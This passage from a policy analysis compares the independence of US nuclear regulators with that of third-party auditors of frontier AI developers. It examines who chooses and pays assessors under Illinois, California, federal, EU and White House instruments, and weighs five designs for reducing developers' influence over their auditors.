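Separating the regulator from the promoter determines who employs the regulators, but not how much access they have to plants. Since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, usually at least two at each site. They have offices on site and can walk through the plant, read its logs and watch its staff at work. They report to the NRC, which chooses them, pays them and decides when they leave.

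These inspectors have much of the access that embedded evaluators want from AI developers, and the plant cannot withdraw it. To limit the familiarity threat, the NRC has long capped postings at seven years. Each rotation replaces an experienced inspector with one who needs time to learn the plant. An AI developer's systems change so quickly that an evaluator's knowledge of them could become outdated much sooner, which suggests shorter postings with some overlap between evaluators.

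Regulators with good access can still fail. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, although resident inspectors had been on site throughout. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run into February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The agency gave weight to the company's finances even though the owner had no power to dismiss it and it had no duty to promote nuclear power.

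### When the regulated party has to pay

The companies that own reactors pay for most of the NRC's work. Its budget was $944.1 million in fiscal year 2025, according to the agency's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Since 1990 Congress has required the NRC to recover most of its budget from fees. Owners pay an annual fee of about $5 million for each operating reactor, and companies also pay by the hour for the agency's work on their applications.

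An agency funded this way would fail the simplest test of independence, but a reactor owner can't choose another regulator, negotiate the price or reward a lenient report. If it doesn't pay, the NRC can suspend or revoke its licence. In the condition for honest reporting, s, the NRC's chance of losing its client, is therefore close to zero, so the size of the fee matters little. Gujarat's central pool also separated payment from the content of the report.

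| Assessor | Who pays | Can the company choose the assessor? | Can the company end the assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC inspectors | Mostly reactor owners, under rules set by law | No | Only by giving up its licence |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes | Yes, subject to its contract |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors | Yes | Yes, because no law requires it |

Despite its donor funding, METR is in a weaker position than the NRC on two of the three counts.

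Reactor owners can still act together through Congress, which decides how much the NRC may spend. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that handled the agency's budget, threatened deep cuts unless it changed how it regulated. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, refer to the NRC's "near-death experience" in that decade. In 2000 the NRC adopted a new inspection system that concentrates on the greatest risks. The new system may have been an improvement, but the NRC adopted it after being threatened with budget cuts.

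The NRC also can't spend the fees it collects without Congress's approval. When Congress failed to pass a budget, the NRC announced on its website that it had stopped normal operations, except for critical safety work and some other priorities. An AI levy would have the same weakness if a legislature had to approve spending the money each year.

The industry also pays for its own assessor. After Three Mile Island, reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund through membership dues. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Because the industry's insurer requires membership, INPO can criticise a member without much fear that it will leave. Owners also have reason to want strict inspections, because one company's accident can turn the public against them all.

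INPO keeps its grades confidential. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it down in 1987, when operators were found asleep on duty. In early 1988 INPO sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism got results only after the regulator had acted, and in the meantime the plant's neighbours did not know about it. An industry body can therefore add expertise and peer pressure to public regulation, but it is a poor substitute for a public regulator.

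### Did separation slow construction?

Some supporters of nuclear power blame the split for the industry's decline. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, reports that many observers regard the AEC's abolition as a turning point. A regulator has a reason to be slow if it is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for plants that open. The NRC recovers roughly the same total however many hours it bills, so extra hours billed to one applicant mainly reduce what other companies owe. This weakens the complaint that hourly billing gives the regulator little reason to hurry.

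The timing also counts against the theory. Under the AEC, the average review of a construction permit had already grown from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970. Decades later, Congress increased the NRC's budget by two-thirds to prepare for a wave of applications that never came, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, received their licences in 2012, about four years after their owner applied. They began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, so construction took much longer than licensing. NRC rules may have added to the construction time, but regulators' lack of goodwill cannot explain most of it.

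### New pressure on the NRC

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The new statement, adopted in January 2025, describes the agency's job as protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. That word is closer to promotion than anything in the NRC's original task, although a regulator can enable an industry without favouring it, by making decisions promptly.

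President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. He also told the agency to enforce the deadlines by capping the hourly fees it can recover, so a thorough review that runs late would cost it money. Companies still would not control the fees, but the government would be using them to reward speed, which gives fees an influence over the NRC's judgement that they did not have before.

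In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner and former chairman, without giving a cause. The 1974 act allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said his dismissal was contrary to the law. The White House's defenders argue that voters should be able to hold a president responsible for every agency in the executive branch. That is a serious constitutional argument, but accepting it would let a president who wants more reactors remove the people who can refuse to license them. Honest reporting depends on commissioners facing little risk of losing their jobs for an unwelcome decision, and that risk is no longer close to zero.

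Another order from May 2025 directed the Department of Energy to speed up its own approval of test reactors, including some outside its national laboratories. The department inherited the AEC's development work, so for those reactors the same organisation again both promotes the technology and decides whether it is safe.

The NRC's 2026 report on how the United States meets the convention reflects the change. In the chapter on the regulator, the agency wrote that it has a critical role in "supporting America's nuclear energy future" and planned to align its programmes with national priorities "such as clean nuclear energy deployment and public safety". Other countries review these reports, but the convention gives them no power to make a government restore its regulator's independence.

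## AI audit laws and government institutes: who appoints and pays the assessor

Reactor owners pay for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's work, but they cannot choose or dismiss the regulator. Illinois, the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, also has developers pay, but its 2026 law lets them choose the auditor. A central safeguard in the law is that the fee may not depend on the audit's result. Most other AI laws, bills and agreements from 2025 and 2026 also leave the choice to the developer or require no outside assessment.

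| Instrument | Who must be assessed | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | The developer | The developer | Law; audits start in January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Any company that wants an assessment | The assessed company may pay | Law; state criteria due by January 2028 |
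| California AB 1405 | Nobody; it regulates auditors | The audited company | Not fixed; auditors pay a registration fee | Law; registration compulsory from January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside audit required | – | – | Law; takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Signatories' most capable models, with exceptions | The developer | Not fixed | In use since August 2025 |
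| White House Accord | The six signatories | The company | Not fixed | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Large frontier developers | The developer | The developer | Bill; sponsors are rewriting it |
| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment | The very largest developers | The developer, from a list of licensed firms | Not fixed | Bill; sponsors are rewriting it |

### Illinois

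Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year from 1 January 2028 to audit their compliance with the law, according to the law firm Skadden's guide *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls and must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, describes a ban on any financial interest between auditor and developer other than the fee. The developer must give the auditor whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini. Evaluators such as METR have had to negotiate for such access.

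The fee rule bars a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor could lose future business over a critical report.

The developer also writes much of the standard it is audited against. According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit covers the part of the law on safety frameworks, and the auditor describes the developer's compliance "(or lack thereof)" and makes recommendations. A company will find vague promises easy to keep. Developers revise their frameworks often, so a yearly audit may also have to cover several sets of promises.

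The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. If the report reveals a violation, only the state can seek a civil penalty.

### California's two laws and their critics

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. Neither requires a developer to hire anyone.

Under SB 813, whose enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. They must be independent of the company they assess in both operations and management. The company may pay them reasonable market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and on any change in its funding that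 affects its independence, but the law does not require it to publish its findings.

The main reward for a company that volunteers is that an audit counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone later sues over harm. An earlier version of the bill could have protected developers from liability for certified models, according to Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. That protection would have given companies equally strong reasons to seek certification and to choose the most lenient certifier. Lawmakers also dropped a planned state commission, which was still in the bill in January. That month, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) named Fathom, Andrew Freedman's non-profit, as the bill's source.

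AB 1405 requires the state to open a public registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bans unregistered people from selling the audits it covers, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek or negotiate a job with a company while auditing it. Violations can lead to removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general.

The METR evaluator who was talking to Anthropic about a job would have broken that rule if it had applied to METR's assessment. It probably would not have applied, because SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and AB 1405 is likely to follow that definition. An earlier draft of AB 1405 also barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law contains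 neither 12-month period, but its general ban on interests that would reasonably be expected to impair independence might still apply to a recent employee.

OpenAI and Anthropic backed both bills, which committed them to little because they can ignore SB 813, and AB 1405 binds only auditors. The clearest opposition came from the California Chamber of Commerce, whose witness, Laura Bennett, told a committee that an earlier draft of AB 1405 was "premature", according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. She argued that AI auditing had no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, so a registry would encourage questionable audits and create distrust. Rob Ellerveld, who runs the Transparency Coalition, testified in favour of the bill and compared AI audits to audits of financial statements, which he said businesses could not work without.

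Bennett was right about the standards. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has no obvious reason to shield developers from scrutiny, also thinks it is too early to speak of auditing. But SB 813 requires the state to publish its criteria a year before the registry becomes compulsory in 2029, so California has some time to fix the problem. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards requiring audits.

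### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, is the furthest-reaching. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It provides for two kinds of assessor.

The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois. It would apply to companies that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. The auditor would have to name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, which is more than METR's policy requires. The company could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking.

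Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier, a private firm approved by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would assess the company continuously and report at least every six months. It would have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, including the company's rivals. The department would write the rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and the bill does not specify who would pay the verifier.

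Several provisions address weaknesses in today's voluntary agreements. The verifier would send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a draft that the government had not seen. The department could overrule redactions it considered too broad and order an extra assessment to check an earlier one. If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

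The licence also gives verifiers a financial reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to pose unacceptable risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. A firm with five clients would therefore risk losing all five by being lenient with one. This is DeAngelo's "collateral bond", enforced by a regulator. However, a verifier worried about its licence could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, and the department would then struggle to tell which ones mattered.

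The bill would also weaken the threat by giving licensed verifiers immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct. They would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that, so it would be hard to expose a dishonest one.

The bill had not left committee by early December. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, but she had not yet released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unfinished bills die when the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*,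 found it unclear what they will do about AI. Ted Lieu, an incoming Democratic leader, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### New York, the European Union and the White House

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state will instead have an office for AI developers inside its Department of Financial Services, which mostly supervises banks and insurers and so has little reason to promote AI companies.

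The European Union's AI Act requires companies that train the most capable general-purpose models to control serious risks, and signing the EU's voluntary code of practice is one way to show that they do. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to bring in qualified outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A company can skip them if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a great deal because so few evaluators are available.

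The company chooses the evaluators, as in Illinois, but the code's definition of independence rules out financial, operational and management dependence. California's very similar wording omits "financial". The code does not clearly forbid paid work, because one fee need not create dependence. Signatories publish summaries of their assessments only where that helps to reduce the risks.

The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, a power no American state has. The developer has no say in whom the office appoints. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

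The White House Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The assessor checks whether the company's own controls work and reports to a committee of the company's board, which must see that any problems are fixed. The quoted commitments do not define "independent", specify who pays or require publication. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the government appoints no common auditor and sets no single method of testing.

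| Instrument | Test of independence | What the public sees | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No financial interest beyond a fee that ignores the result | Summary and redacted report | Recommendations; possible civil penalty |
| California SB 813 | No operational or management dependence | The assessor's methods and funding changes | Nothing automatic; evidence in a lawsuit |
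| California AB 1405 | No job talks during the audit; no interest that would impair judgement | The auditor's registration details | Nothing automatic; the report goes to the audited company |
| EU code | No financial, operational or management dependence | Summaries, where they reduce risk | The AI Office can demand changes; fines under the AI Act |
| White House Accord | Not defined | No commitment to publish | The board committee sees that it is fixed |
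| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | No financial interest on either side; fee ignores the result | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million a day for a violation |
| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment | Independence from the AI industry | Summary and redacted report | Corrective action; in an emergency, suspension |

### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so no developer can cut their budgets or decline to rehire them. But developers can refuse them access, since no law in either country requires a company to hand over an unreleased model. An institute that wants to test a developer's next model therefore has the same reason as METR or Apollo to avoid offending that developer.

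Both institutes also sit in departments that promote the industry. AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads the British government's plan to attract AI investment. In February 2025 the department renamed the institute and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose job includes promoting sales of American AI abroad. In June 2025 the department renamed the centre and gave it the task of guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

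Like AISI and CAISI, the Atomic Energy Commission combined promotion and safety, but it could license or refuse a reactor. The institutes cannot stop a release, so they have less power to abuse. The more realistic danger is that a minister seeking a developer's investment would prefer to keep the developer's test results private. Outsiders know about some of the problems that the institutes have helped developers fix, but much less about their unpublished findings.

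The American arrangement has become less transparent. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their newest models. The National Security Agency has a central role, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). An intelligence agency has the expertise to test a model's hacking skills, but it may also want to use those skills itself. In August, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the government had kept the framework private and that smaller developers had complained.

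CAISI also lacks a secure legal basis, so it relies on the goodwill of a single administration and is poorly placed to publish findings that embarrass it. A House committee approved Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November he hoped that, before the new Congress begins, he could pass an AI bill dating from the summer. The version described in Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

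### Five ways to cut the tie

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, works on how AI should be audited. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out its main proposals, which grade audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. The lowest level covers short audits with limited access, and the highest covers continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want the lowest level to become the norm for frontier developers soon, with the leading companies aiming for the next one up.

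Labelling each audit by level would stop a company from presenting a brief visit as a thorough inspection. But the company could still choose a friendly auditor at any level, and AVERI's proposals leave open who should pay. At least five designs would reduce the developer's influence over its auditor.

**A regulator chooses the auditor and the developer pays.** This is close to the Gujarat experiment and has the best evidence of the five designs. The difficulty is that few people are qualified to audit. If five organisations could audit a developer and three had recently employed its staff or taken its money, a random draw would have only two to choose from. The regulator must also be able to recognise a good auditor, and NISA in Japan could not even judge the operators it supervised. None of the American instruments uses this design. The closest to it is the AI Office's power to appoint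 experts.

A levy on developers could fund independent assessment. METR wanted about $15 million for its work in 2026. Ten organisations of that size would cost $150 million a year, or $25 million for each of the six companies that signed the accord, which they could easily afford. But somebody would still have to choose the assessors and get them access. Politicians who control the money can also threaten to cut it, as Senator Domenici did with the NRC. The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law both charge developers a registration fee, but neither uses it to pay for audits.

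Competing private verifiers, licensed by the state, could grow faster than a government agency and pay better salaries, which matters in a field so short of staff. But developers would shop around. If the state licensed two strict firms and one lenient one, and every developer hired the lenient one, the strict firms would have to relax their standards or close. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by threatening verifiers with the loss of their licence, which works only if the Commerce Department would revoke the licence of a firm that the biggest American AI companies liked.

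An AISI with the legal power to demand access would not depend on the developer's money or goodwill. It would still depend on the government, and Christopher Hanson's dismissal from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows how quickly a government can remove an assessor who stands in the way of its plans. Placing the institute outside the ministry that promotes AI would help, though Congress took 20 years to separate nuclear regulation from promotion at the Atomic Energy Commission, and that separation did not protect Hanson. Developers can also offer the institute's best staff several times a civil servant's salary.

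If developers had to insure against the harm their models cause, insurers would lose money when assessments were wrong, so they would want accurate ones. But insurers judge risk from records of past accidents, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes. Insurers also cap payouts. If a policy covered $1 billion and an accident cost $50 billion, the insurer would bear 2% of the loss and would have no financial reason to care about the rest.
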